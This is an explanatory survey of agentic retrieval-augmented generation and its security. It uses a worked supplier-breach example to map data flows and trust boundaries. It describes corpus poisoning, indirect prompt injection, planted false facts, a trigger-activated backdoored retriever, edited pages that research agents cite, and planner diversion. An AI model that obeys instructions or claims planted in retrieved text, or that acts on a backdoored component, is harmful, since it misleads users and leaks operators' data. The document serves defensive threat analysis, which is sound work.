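# Security of retrieval-augmented generation that plans, grades and corrects its own searches

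## How a pipeline that plans, grades and corrects its retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Without these documents, the model can draw only on its training data, which ends at a cutoff date and has limited coverage of specialised fields. It may fabricate answers where that data has gaps. Supplying documents reduces these errors and lets an operator update the system's information by editing the document collection, without retraining the model.

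The first RAG systems searched once and answered. Newer ones use a model to plan the searches, grade the results and, if the results look poor, search again, sometimes in a different place. This is called agentic retrieval. Each added step passes text from one part of the system to another, and some of that text comes from people whom neither the operator nor the user has reason to trust.

### The fixed pipeline

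A fixed pipeline needs a corpus (the collection of documents to search), a retriever and an answering model. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages, often of a hundred words or so, and runs each one through an encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its training places texts on related subjects close together. The retriever embeds the user's question in the same way, compares it with the stored passages and keeps the $k$ that lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, express the procedure in two formulas, which in slightly adapted notation are:

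$$R(q, C) = \operatorname{Top}_k\big(\{\sigma(E(q), E(d_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\big), \qquad y = F\big(q, R(q, C), P\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $C$ the corpus of $N$ passages $d_i$, $E$ the encoder, and $\sigma$ a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The answering model $F$ takes the question, the $k$ passages and the operator's standing instructions $P$, and generates the answer $y$.

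A corpus may hold millions of passages while $k$ is often five or ten, so the ranking determines which few are retrieved. The ranking depends only on how closely each passage resembles the query, and $\sigma$ has no term for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

### Planner, grader, router and fallback

Some questions need facts that one search cannot find. If a user asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied, the first search may return five passages about the building. The system then needs to search for Jørn Utzon, whose name is not in the question and comes only from the first search. A planner is the model or step that splits a question into sub-queries and uses earlier results to choose the next search. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a review of agentic retrieval, traces the idea through several methods. In Self-Ask, a model writes follow-up questions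 and sends them to a search engine. IRCoT alternates reasoning steps with searches. In ReAct (2023), a model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and repeats. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the ReAct cycle as the foundation of current agentic retrieval.

Planners also reword users' questions, because the embedding of a short question may be far from those of the longer passages that answer it, even when the subject is the same. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on four collections with NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Searching with the user's own words scored 50.3 on average. Rewriting every question raised the average to 52.8, and letting an agent decide whether and how to rewrite raised it to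 55.6. The agent's whole gain came from two collections, one of general questions and one of claims to verify. On the other two, a finance set and an English-usage forum, its queries did slightly worse than the original questions.

The planner may also decide that no search is needed. In the same study, an agent made this decision almost without error in the two narrow domains. On the fact-checking set, it did slightly worse than a system that always searches, probably because almost any factual question looks as if it belongs in that set.

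A retriever set to return $k$ passages does so even when none is useful, and irrelevant text can make the answer worse than no text at all. The grader, a model or step that scores how well a retrieved passage fits the query, addresses this problem. It usually processes the query and passage together, which permits a finer comparison than measuring the distance between two embeddings made separately. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested a similar component, a re-ranker that reorders the twenty nearest passages, and it raised the average score on two collections from 45.5 to 48.0.

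The router is the rule that determines, based on the grades, whether the system accepts the passages, searches again with another query, or searches somewhere else. In many systems it is just a couple of thresholds.

Rewording a query does not help when the corpus lacks the answer. A company's handbook, for example, will not cover a tax rule that changed last week. For such cases, designers added a fallback that switches to another source, usually web search, after a poor grade. Of the four parts, the fallback most plainly changes the system's exposure, because it replaces a collection that the operator chose with pages that anyone can publish.

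### The loop, written out

Put together, the parts form a loop. Let $h_t$ be the history at round $t$, which at the start contains only the user's question $q$. Write $\pi$ for the planner and $C_t$ for the source it searches in that round. One round is then:

$$q_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad D_t = R(q_t, C_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \cup \{q_t, D_t\}$$

In round $t$, the planner reads the question and the history, issues the query $q_t$, and receives the documents $D_t$. The query and documents are then added to the history. This repeats until the planner returns a stop signal or the number of rounds reaches a limit $T_{max}$, and the answering model writes its answer from the final history. If the pipeline has a grader, it scores $D_t$ before any passages are added to the history, and the router decides which passages to add and which source to search next.

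Mishra and colleagues describe the same scheme more fully as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without access to the true state of its surroundings. Here the hidden state is the needed knowledge somewhere in the corpus, and the agent has access only to what its searches have returned. In their version, the model can also add its own intermediate conclusions to the history, so a conclusion drawn from a bad passage can remain there after the passage is gone.

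The fixed pipeline is the special case with one round and $q_0 = q$, where a retrieved passage can influence only the answer. In the loop, the planner reads $D_t$ before it writes $q_{t+1}$, so a passage can also influence the next query and, through it, whether the system retrieves passages that confirm or contradict the first one.

It is not settled whether the extra rounds improve retrieval. Ferrazzi and colleagues found that their agent searched again in about 10% of cases, and that it already had 53% of the documents it then received. Its average score was 43.9, compared with 45.5 for a single plain search. These figures disadvantage the loop because they count only what the last query returned, which gives no credit for documents found earlier, and because the two collections consist of questions with one to three relevant documents each, not chains like the Utzon example. It is clearer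 that the loop uses more resources. Across their collections, the agentic version used 3.3 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) and took 1.5 times as long.

### Corrective RAG

The reference algorithm for grading and correction is Corrective RAG (CRAG), which Yan, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). They designed it to fit between the retriever and the answering model in any existing pipeline. Its grader, which they call a retrieval evaluator, is a version of the language model T5-large with 0.77 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of the answering models they paired it with. They trained it on PopQA, a set of questions about individual people, places and works. For each question, they labeled the passage from the subject's own Wikipedia page as a positive example (1) and other retrieved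 passages as negatives (−1).

At run time, the evaluator scores each retrieved passage (generally ten per question) against the question, from −1 to 1. The pipeline then compares the scores with two thresholds to give the whole batch a single grade.

| Verdict | Condition (thresholds for PopQA) | What the answering model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above 0.59 | Filtered text from the retrieved passages |
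| Incorrect | Every passage scores below −0.99 | Filtered text from the web; the retrieved passages go |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Both |

To filter passages, CRAG cuts each one into strips of a few sentences, and the same evaluator scores every strip against the question. CRAG drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most the best five, and joins them in order. For the web branch, ChatGPT condenses the question into at most three keywords, and a commercial search service returns links. CRAG takes the first five, preferring Wikipedia because, according to Yan and colleagues, open web pages risk bringing in bias or unreliable claims. The evaluator then selects paragraphs from those pages much as it selects strips.

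They set the thresholds for each task by trial, choosing 0.5 and −0.91 for health claims and school science questions, and 0.95 and −0.91 for writing biographies. For PopQA, an Incorrect verdict requires all ten passages to score within 0.01 of the minimum, −1, whereas a single passage above 0.59 is enough for Correct. After a Correct verdict, the refinement step processes all ten passages, so text from the other nine only has to score above the strip threshold of −0.5. They added the middle verdict because early trials with only Correct and Incorrect left the system too dependent on the evaluator's accuracy.

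On PopQA, CRAG with the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 answered 54.9% of questions correctly, against 50.5% for the same model in a fixed pipeline. Adding web results to the fixed pipeline for every question raised its accuracy to 52.2%, so web access does not account for the whole gain. Yan and colleagues also removed parts of CRAG one at a time, and the results suggest that filtering the strips matters most. Accuracy fell to 49.8% without that step, slightly below the fixed pipeline, but by less than two points without any one of the three verdicts. In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) kept the original evaluator, replaced the answering model with the smaller Phi-3-mini, and reached 54.4% without any outside search, against 51.4% for plain RAG. With a Wikipedia lookup in place of the web branch, the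 figure was 53.2%. These are single runs, and differences of a point mean little, but they suggest that web search, the part of CRAG with the largest security consequences, contributes rather little to its accuracy on PopQA.

The evaluator classified retrieval quality correctly 84.3% of the time on PopQA, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT under three different prompts. The test questions were held out but were of the kind the evaluator had trained on, which favored it, and the ChatGPT model is now several generations old. Yalavarthi's analysis of nine examples suggests that the evaluator responds mostly to whether names in the question recur in the passage. In his run, a little under half of the questions received a verdict that triggers a web search.

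CRAG corrects its retrieval only once. It filters the pages from the web search but has no rule for checking the result and trying again, so the answering model writes from whatever material it has. Systems in the ReAct line make the same kind of judgement inside the search loop. Choi and colleagues name two, Search-o1 and WebThinker, in which a reasoning model detects a gap in its knowledge, searches, reads and may search again many times before answering. These systems often have no separate grader, and the planning model itself reads the passages and continues in the direction that seems most promising.

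### Self-RAG: a model that grades for itself

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before CRAG, trained the answering model itself to do the grading. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time and, between sentences, emits special symbols called reflection tokens. One kind indicates whether a search would help with the next sentence. The other three grade a passage's relevance, its support for the sentence just written (full, partial or none), and the response's usefulness on a scale of one to five.

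When the model calls for a search, it processes the returned passages in parallel and drafts one candidate sentence from each. For a candidate $y_t$ based on passage $d$, with $x$ the user's input and $y_{<t}$ the text so far, the score is:

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + \sum_{G} w^{G} s_t^{G}$$

The first term is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. The sum runs over the three kinds of grade, where $s_t^G$ is the probability of the best grade in group $G$ divided by the total probability of all grades in that group, and $w^G$ is a weight that the operator chooses. A higher weight on support favours sentences that stay close to their sources. The system keeps the best-scoring continuations and generates the next sentence from them.

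The grades originally come from another model. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of reflection token, trained a critic model to imitate those labels, and used the critic to insert the tokens throughout the training text. The answering model learned to produce these tokens the same way it learns to produce words, so the system doesn't need the critic at run time and uses the answering model alone.

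Self-RAG's grading cannot be separated from the model that learned it. When Yan and colleagues ran the Self-RAG procedure with an ordinary LLaMA-2, which had not been trained on the grading tokens, PopQA accuracy dropped to 29.0%, compared with 50.5% for a fixed pipeline using the same model. CRAG's evaluator, by contrast, works with any answering model, and an operator can log its scores, replace it or run it in isolation. In Self-RAG, the same model grades the text and writes the answer in one context, and nothing in the design prevents a passage that sways the answer from also swaying the grades.

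### What deployed systems do

Commercial products use only some of these parts. According to *Agentic retrieval in Azure AI Search*, Microsoft's documentation for a company search service, an application sends the user's query and the conversation history to a "knowledge base", the component that runs the retrieval. At the low and medium reasoning effort settings, a language model turns both into focused sub-queries and corrects spelling. The minimal setting skips this planning and passes the query straight on. All sub-queries then run at the same time, by keyword, by embedding or both. A re-ranker orders the results of each, and the service merges them into one response, optionally with source references and a log of the steps.

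Since the sub-queries run together, the results of one cannot change the wording of another in the same batch. They can still affect later searches through the conversation history, because the planner receives earlier answers, and any retrieved text they repeat, with the next question. The sources also differ widely in who can write to them. Microsoft lists search indexes, file storage, SharePoint (its document-sharing product) and the web through Bing as sources for a knowledge base, which may use several of them. According to Choi and colleagues, Deep Research, the long-form research mode in ChatGPT and Gemini, goes further and searches over many rounds.

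### The security terms

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between components that different parties control or that deserve different degrees of trust. A web page crosses one when it enters the history, because a stranger wrote it and the planner will read it alongside the user's question. Sending a query to an outside search engine crosses another boundary in the opposite direction.

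*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups what an attacker can damage under three classical headings, adapted to retrieval. An attack on integrity makes the system retrieve, state or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. An attack on confidentiality infers or extracts protected knowledge from the corpus. The survey's definition of protected knowledge includes material that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy allows, so a system can breach confidentiality with a document it was allowed to read.

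Poisoning means placing or editing documents so that a retriever returns them and they change the output. It dominates the research, and 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues catalogued describe attacks that start by tampering with content before retrieval. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern. Its attacker picks a question and a false answer, and can add a few texts to the corpus. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker can neither read the corpus nor query the retriever or the answering model. The paper derives two conditions that a planted text must meet. The text must rank among the top $k$ for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the answering model must produce the attacker's answer when given this text alone (the generation condition).

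Planting five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones from the question set Natural Questions produced an attack success rate of up to 97%. This rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, here the false answer. It ranged from 88% to 97% across eight answering models of the time. The attack worked best when the planted texts both carried the false claim and were tuned for retrieval. Texts that the retriever always returned but that carried no false claim succeeded in 3% of trials. Texts that carried the claim but were not tuned for retrieval were returned only about half the time and succeeded in 69% of trials.

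The 97% success rate comes from a hard case for the defender, in which the retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so almost all the retrieved text was the attacker's. Zou and colleagues also had the retriever return fifty passages on another question set, HotpotQA. About a tenth of those passages were planted, and the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. They also tried the attack on systems that grade their retrieval or run it in a loop. It succeeded in 70% to 87% of trials against CRAG and Self-RAG, and in 52% to 72% against a ReAct agent.

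*CorruptRAG*, a later attack described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs one planted text per question, while its predecessor used five. Choi and colleagues later ran the PoisonedRAG method against two looping systems with newer models, and it succeeded in at most 10% of trials. Their attacker wanted a harmful response rather than a plausible wrong fact, and models may resist giving harmful responses for other reasons, so the two results are not directly comparable.

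Poisoning describes how a text gets in, and two further terms describe what it contains. The first, indirect prompt injection, is the use of instructions hidden in retrieved content, which a model follows as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The attacker never talks to the system. The attack needs only a user with an ordinary request, a model acting for that user and an outside source. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats the fault as one of authority, because the source's text directs the system even though the source has no legitimate standing to do so. The weakness is general because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text.

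Data-only manipulation steers a model with claims or framing that contain no instruction. PoisonedRAG's planted texts, for example, assert a false fact and leave the model to repeat it. This matters because many defences look for commands. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which studies language models that help investigators examine digital evidence, points out that a detector built to catch injected instructions will find none when the evidence contains only a false statement. False statements do not reliably work, however. The same article cites a test in which planted comments claimed that a piece of code had already passed an audit, and the verdicts of eight code-review models did not change significantly.

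## The data flows and trust boundaries

A planted text does harm only where some part of the pipeline reads it and acts on it. To find those places, security engineers use threat modelling, which involves drawing a data-flow diagram and examining it line by line. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of element in the basic diagram: external entities (people or systems outside the design), processes, data stores, and the flows between them. The engineer marks the trust boundaries and then asks what could go wrong at each element. STRIDE, the Microsoft method that most such work starts from, lists six kinds of threat to check for: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

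These diagrams grow quickly. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined a small company's tool that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It had ten processes, seven data stores and 27 flows. Only three processes used a language model, and the researchers confined their analysis to the AI-assisted processes and the flows in and out of them. The diagrams here are similarly selective and omit logins, billing and network equipment, which a retrieval pipeline shares with any other web service.

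### From three flows to nine

The fixed pipeline needs one line:

```
user --question--> retriever --passages--> answering model --answer--> user
```

The retriever reads from the corpus. Outsiders can affect this system by asking a question or by getting text into the corpus, and data moves in one direction. A threat model can therefore examine each part in turn, as Tran and colleagues do. In their model, the corpus determines what information is available, the retriever determines what the system selects, and the answering model determines how the system uses the selection.

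Agentic retrieval has more parts, and some of its lines lead back to earlier ones:

```
user --F1--> planner --F2--> retriever --F3--> grader --F4--> router

router --F5--> outside search --F6--> grader
router --F7--> planner
router --F8--> answering model --F9--> user, logs, caches, memory
```

The router triggers F5, but the planner or a small dedicated model writes the query. The table lists the nine flows, who controls the data in each, which component or person acts on it, and which boundary it crosses, if any.

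| Flow | Who controls the data | Who acts on it | Does it cross a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: question to planner | The user | The planner | Yes, from user to operator |
| F2: sub-queries to retriever | The planner, influenced by whatever it has read | The retriever, using some set of access rights | Only if another company hosts the index, or if the retriever may read more than the user |
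| F3: passages to grader | Anyone who can write to the source | The grader | Yes, unless only trusted staff can write there |
| F4: verdict to router | The grader, influenced by the passage it scored | The router | The parts have one owner, but a stranger's text can determine the value |
| F5: rewritten query to outside search | The planner or a rewriting model | The search service, and anyone who can watch the traffic | Yes, outward |
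| F6: outside pages into the pipeline | Publishers and editors of pages, and the service that ranks them | The grader, or the planner directly | Yes, inward |
| F7: accepted passages back to the planner | The writers behind F3 and F6 | The planner | Yes, because a stranger's text reaches the part that chooses the next search |
| F8: accepted passages to the answering model | The writers behind F3 and F6 | The answering model | Yes, for the same reason |
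| F9: answers and intermediate results to users, logs, caches and memory | The answering model and the planner | Users, staff who read logs, and later sessions | Yes, to other people and to later questions |

The entries for F4, F7 and F8 depart from a common convention. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a threat model of a healthcare system, divides the system into eight zones with different privileges. It treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure because the components there trust each other. If the grader, router, planner and answering model all run on the operator's own servers, that rule would treat F4, F7 and F8 as secure. But a grader's score doesn't make a web page more reliable. Because a language model reads instructions and data in one stream, it matters who wrote the text as well as who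 owns the machine it came from.

F4 carries the grader's verdict to the router. The verdict is a number or a label, so nobody can hide an instruction in it. But the grader computes it from text that an outsider may have written, and that outsider can influence which branch the router takes without access to the router itself.

F7 and F8 carry the same passages, but a passage can change the next search through F7 and the answer through F8. An odd query at F2 or F5 is not always a sign of an attack. Mishra and colleagues describe retrieval drift, in which an agent that keeps rewording its queries gradually moves away from the user's need, and this also happens when none of the documents are malicious.

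The planner's own output also needs checking. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, treats the language model as an untrusted generator of commands, whose output the surrounding software must check before executing it. On that view, F2 and F5 need inspection even when the operator runs every component. The paper also defines a trusted computing base, the set of parts whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. This set includes the model's weights, the operator's standing instructions, and the indexes of private documents, but not user input or outside content. The division works for a contracts database that two lawyers maintain, but less well for a company wiki, which is private but has hundreds of authors.

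Real systems merge or drop some of the nine flows. Corrective RAG has no F7, and Self-RAG has no separate F4. A ReAct agent without its own grader sends F3 and F6 straight to the planner. Azure's service runs its sub-queries in one batch, so F7 operates only between user turns.

### A question about suppliers

Suppose an employee asks which of the firm's backup-storage suppliers has had a breach since its contract began. The firm has three, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar. The pipeline can search a wiki that all staff can edit and a private index of contracts, which the legal team maintains and only some staff may read. It uses web search as a fallback.

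Alder had a breach in 2021, before its contract began in March 2022. Birch's contract began in June 2024, and the company has had no known breach. Cedar's contract began in January 2025, and the company had a breach that May. The correct answer is Cedar.

A fixed pipeline would probably fail here. It would search once with the employee's own words, and the nearest passages would be breach notification clauses, which every supplier's contract contains.

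The agentic pipeline starts with the question and the employee's identity (F1). The planner has no names to search for yet, so its first sub-query searches the contracts index for backup-storage contracts (F2). Three contracts go to the grader (F3), which scores them as relevant (F4), and the router sends them to the planner (F7). The planner now has three names and three start dates.

In the second round it sends the wiki one sub-query per supplier (F2). The wiki returns a note on Alder's 2021 breach, a note that a colleague checked Birch's record last spring and found nothing, and, for Cedar, only instructions for opening an account (F3). The notes on Alder and Birch score well and go to the planner (F7). The Cedar page scores poorly, which triggers the fallback (F4).

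The planner writes a web query such as "Cedar backup storage data breach since January 2025" (F5). The search returns five pages, including a trade-press report of the May breach and Cedar's notice to customers (F6). The grader accepts these two and returns them to the planner (F7), which then stops searching. The answering model receives contracts, wiki notes and web pages together (F8) and names Cedar. Its answer goes to the employee, and copies go to a log, a cache that serves repeated questions, and perhaps the assistant's long-term memory (F9).

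The answer depends on comparing a private date with a public one, so an attacker can corrupt it by changing the date of a real breach. Changing Cedar's breach date to November 2024 clears Cedar, and changing Alder's to 2023 implicates Alder. Both false statements are ordinary factual claims that contain no instructions.

Because the note on Birch scored well, the pipeline never searched the web for Birch. If Birch had a breach last week, the answer omits it, whether or not the colleague wrote the note in good faith.

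The web query reveals to a search company that someone at this firm is interested in Cedar and in January 2025. An outsider could not have got either fact from the contracts index. The cached answer can cause a similar leak inside the firm if it later reaches a colleague who isn't allowed to read the contracts.

The amount of outside text also grows. At $k = 5$ passages per search, a fixed pipeline reads five passages from its single search. This run searched the contracts index once, the wiki three times and the web once, so its grader read up to 25 passages. Up to 20 of those came from the wiki, which any employee can write to, and the web, which any publisher can write to.

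### The attacker positions

In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify attackers by their position relative to the system. A deep research agent reads the open web over many rounds and writes a report with citations. The paper defines six positions, C1 to C6, and uses C0 for failures without an attacker, such as references the model made up. The same positions apply to the supplier question. The last column gives the number of studies that assume each position, out of the 34 they reviewed and coded.

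| Position | What it permits in the supplier example | Where it enters | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a page (C1) | Putting up a page that alleges a breach at Birch | F6 | 23 |
| Editor of an existing page (C2) | Changing a date in the wiki or in a public forum thread | F3, F6 | 3 |
| Controller of result slots (C3) | Inserting an entry among the results for the Cedar query | F6 | 2 |
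| Malicious user (C4) | Asking questions designed to draw out contract terms | F1 | 5 |
| Observer of queries (C5) | Learning that the firm is looking into Cedar | F5 | 2 |
| Supplier of a component (C6) | Shipping a retriever that passes over breach reports | Inside the component | 0 |

One study has no attacker and two assume a pair of positions, which is why the column doesn't add up to 34.

An attacker who publishes a new page has to get it ranked highly enough to be read, while one who edits an existing page inherits its ranking and reputation. In WARP, a study by Luo and colleagues, the attacker changed about 13 words on a single page that research agents often retrieve. In simulated tests on three open-source systems, the agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. A filter that distrusts new websites does not stop this attack, because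 the website is old and the rest of the page is genuine.

In Luo and colleagues' scheme, the editor works on public third-party pages, such as forum comments and encyclopedia entries. Inside a firm, every employee is in the editor's position with respect to the wiki. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include a class of insiders with direct access to prompts, secrets or corpora, and focus on unintended mistakes. That focus seems right for a wiki, where a stale note is more likely than a malicious one and can do the same damage.

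The controller of result slots may be an advertiser, a compromised search proxy, or the operator of a search tool. This attacker does not need its content to rank well. The observer reads without changing anything, so the answer shows no sign of the attack.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chose the target question in advance. Luo and colleagues point out that an outsider usually knows neither the user's question nor the queries the agent will derive from it. They want studies to report both the attacker's position and assumed knowledge, because success rates are not comparable otherwise. This lack of knowledge is only a modest handicap for the supplier question, because someone who wants to hide Cedar's breach will never see the employee's wording but can safely guess that some query will contain the words "Cedar" and "breach".

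The supplier of a component has the most direct route of attack. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies a provider who publishes a tampered retriever, which a company then downloads and runs over its own, untouched documents. The tampering takes effect only when a question contains the attacker's chosen trigger. It could suppress useful evidence, keep bringing up one selected document, or prolong the search and raise its cost. On questions with the trigger, a score for overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell by 19 to 31 points out of 100 in the evidence-suppression tests, while on ordinary questions it changed by less than two points. The company would therefore not detect the tampering by testing the retriever on ordinary questions, or by checking the corpus, since every document in it is genuine.

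### Luo and colleagues' five boundaries

The same review marks five trust boundaries, B1 to B5, most of which correspond to flows in the nine-flow map. B1 lies between the user and the agent (F1). B2 lies between the agent and the web (F5 and F6). B3 covers intermediaries on that route who can see the queries (F5) or insert or replace search results (F6). B4 is the feedback from what the agent has read to what it plans next (F7). B5 lies between the finished report and its human or machine readers, and covers part of F9.

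None of the five boundaries lies between the agent and a private store. Luo and colleagues count leaking local documents as a breach of confidentiality, but their boundaries don't cover who may write to the wiki, or whether the retriever uses the employee's access rights or its own (F2 and F3). They also draw no separate boundary for the verdict. They include judging a source's credibility in a stage they call evidence integration, which most of the systems they describe leave to the model's implicit judgement. For a pipeline with a distinct grader and a threshold, that hides F4, the only step where a single number determines whether the system leaves its own sources for the web.

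In other respects, their scheme covers more than the nine flows do. B4 extends to sub-agents that delegate work and share memory, while the nine flows assume one planner. The scheme also follows the report after delivery. If someone publishes the report, it becomes a web page that later searches can retrieve, so F9 of one system feeds F6 of another. The nine flows begin with a user's question, after any tampering with the retriever has already happened. The diagram has no line for that tampering, so an analyst has to check separately who built each box.

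### What the 34 studies cover

Luo and colleagues searched security and machine-learning venues and preprints from January 2023 to September 2026 to see where research has concentrated. They kept 34 studies that had empirical results and an explicit threat model or security goal, and recorded which stages of the process each one involved. Evidence integration appears in 19, retrieval and report generation in 17 each, and planning in 9. Four studies address confidentiality, one addresses availability and cost, and none assumes an attacker in the supply chain.

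The count of nine planning studies overstates the work on F7. By the review's coding, three of the nine concern only malicious users who get an agent to help with harmful requests, and one concerns an observer who reads queries. In the other five, the attacker can place content for the agent to read. Luo and colleagues regard planning as the most neglected stage, and they followed the review with an experiment on it in which invented buying criteria changed an agent's recommendations.

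The only availability study, Agent-Fence, tested 14 classes of attack on eight types of agent. It ranked running up the operator's bill as the most serious class. One benchmark can't settle that ranking, but it suggests that the scarcity of studies doesn't mean the risk is low.

The review behind these counts covers systems that search the web on their own initiative. Its 34 studies exclude any that deal only with a closed knowledge base, meaning a fixed collection such as the contracts index. The review cites such studies as related work, including PoisonedRAG and a paper by Shafran and colleagues that uses "blocker" documents to make a system refuse to answer, which is an attack on availability. Tran and colleagues, whose survey does cover closed collections, describe attacks that infer whether a document is in the corpus, attacks that extract its text, and retrievers tampered with during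 training. The 34 studies therefore understate how much research has examined F2 and F3 in private systems.

Luo and colleagues' count of zero for supply-chain attackers is correct for the studies they coded, but by September 2026 it was no longer true of agentic retrieval in general. Their category covers search interfaces, crawlers, tool servers and sub-agents, and it excludes backdoors in model weights unless these act directly on the research process. Xu, Hua and Xiao studied a tampered retriever that does act on such a process, with repeated searches and a planner that responds to the results, though over a closed corpus. The gap that Luo and colleagues report remains for hostile search interfaces and crawlers.

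### The OWASP lists

Practitioners more often start from a checklist. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation, publishes the best-known ones, which rank security risks. Two apply here. The list for applications built on language models reached its third version in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives its ten entries. The list for agents dates from December 2025, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses incidents to explain its entries. Entries in the same row of the table do not correspond to each other.

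| No. | Language-model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
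| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Both lists cover what the 34 studies neglect. Each has a supply-chain entry in fourth place, and unbounded consumption, which includes running up bills, is sixth on the applications list. Memory has its own entry on the agents' list. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by the entry's co-lead, describes the concern as untrusted input that an agent carries forward after processing it. On the nine-flow map, this is F9 returning in a later session. The article's example is a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code, where a routine developer task could plant a lasting injection.

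According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of experts contributed to the applications list, and the 2026 edition was the first to test their judgement against thousands of real incidents. The ranks do not measure how often each risk occurs, and the experts' judgement did not always match the incident data. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said that experts and incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency, meaning systems with more power to act than they need. A low incident count may mean that injections are hard to recognise afterwards or that attackers have so far found easier methods, and the published ranking does not show which.

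The lists' main limitation for drawing a diagram is that they name kinds of failure, not where failures occur. Prompt injection is a single entry, but in the supplier example an injected instruction could arrive in the question (F1), a wiki note (F3) or a web page (F6), and different people control each of those. Agent goal hijack covers even more places. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data, so one heading covers both the text coming in and the data going out.

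Retrieval appears under vector and embedding weaknesses, now ranked ninth. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, lists insiders and unverified data providers among the sources of poisoned data, which fits the wiki well. But neither list has a heading for search queries that disclose information (F5), or for a router that turns to a less trusted source after a poor grade (F4 to F6). The closest headings are sensitive information disclosure and cascading failures, and an engineer would have to know about these problems already to look for them there.

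Drawing the diagram with an existing method does not guarantee full coverage either. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results of their three threat-modelling methods with an OWASP applications list and found weak support for supply-chain risks and risks involving human behaviour. In the supplier example, these risks would include a downloaded retriever that nobody tested for hidden triggers, and a manager who renews Birch's contract because the answer did not mention it.

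## How retrieved text steers query planning

A passage that returns to the planner through F7 can do damage even if it doesn't answer the user's question, because it only has to change what the system searches for next.

Designers cannot simply remove this flow, because many questions depend on it. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) describes a bridge retrieval path, in which the name needed for a later search appears only in a document found earlier. The questions about the Sydney Opera House and the backup-storage suppliers both follow this path. A planner must therefore let text written by others shape its queries, and the security problem is to recognise when that text has led the planner away from the user's question.

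### Following the question and relying on sound sources

Luo and colleagues list two security goals that a passage on F7 can defeat. Control-flow integrity means that the system's planning and tool calls follow what the user wants, without retrieved content taking over. The term comes from software security, where it means that a running program follows only the paths its code allows. Evidence integrity means that credible sources support the conclusions and planted claims do not sway them.

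Either goal can fail without the other. If someone changes the date of Cedar's breach on a web page, the pipeline still searches for what the employee asked about, but it gives a wrong answer because a source is false. Now suppose instead that the wiki's note on Alder's 2021 breach includes a long, accurate account of the lawsuit that followed. The planner searches for the court's ruling, then for the size of the settlement, and reaches its limit on rounds without ever searching for Cedar. Every page it read was true, and neither a fact-checker nor a detector of injected instructions would flag any of them, but the system stopped pursuing the employee's question.

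The accurate page also shows where the definition of control-flow integrity is hard to apply. An attacker could have written the page to divert the search, or a well-meaning colleague could have written the same words and the planner simply went off topic. The page alone doesn't show which happened. The failure is still identifiable from the user's question, because the settlement has no bearing on whether a supplier had a breach during its contract.

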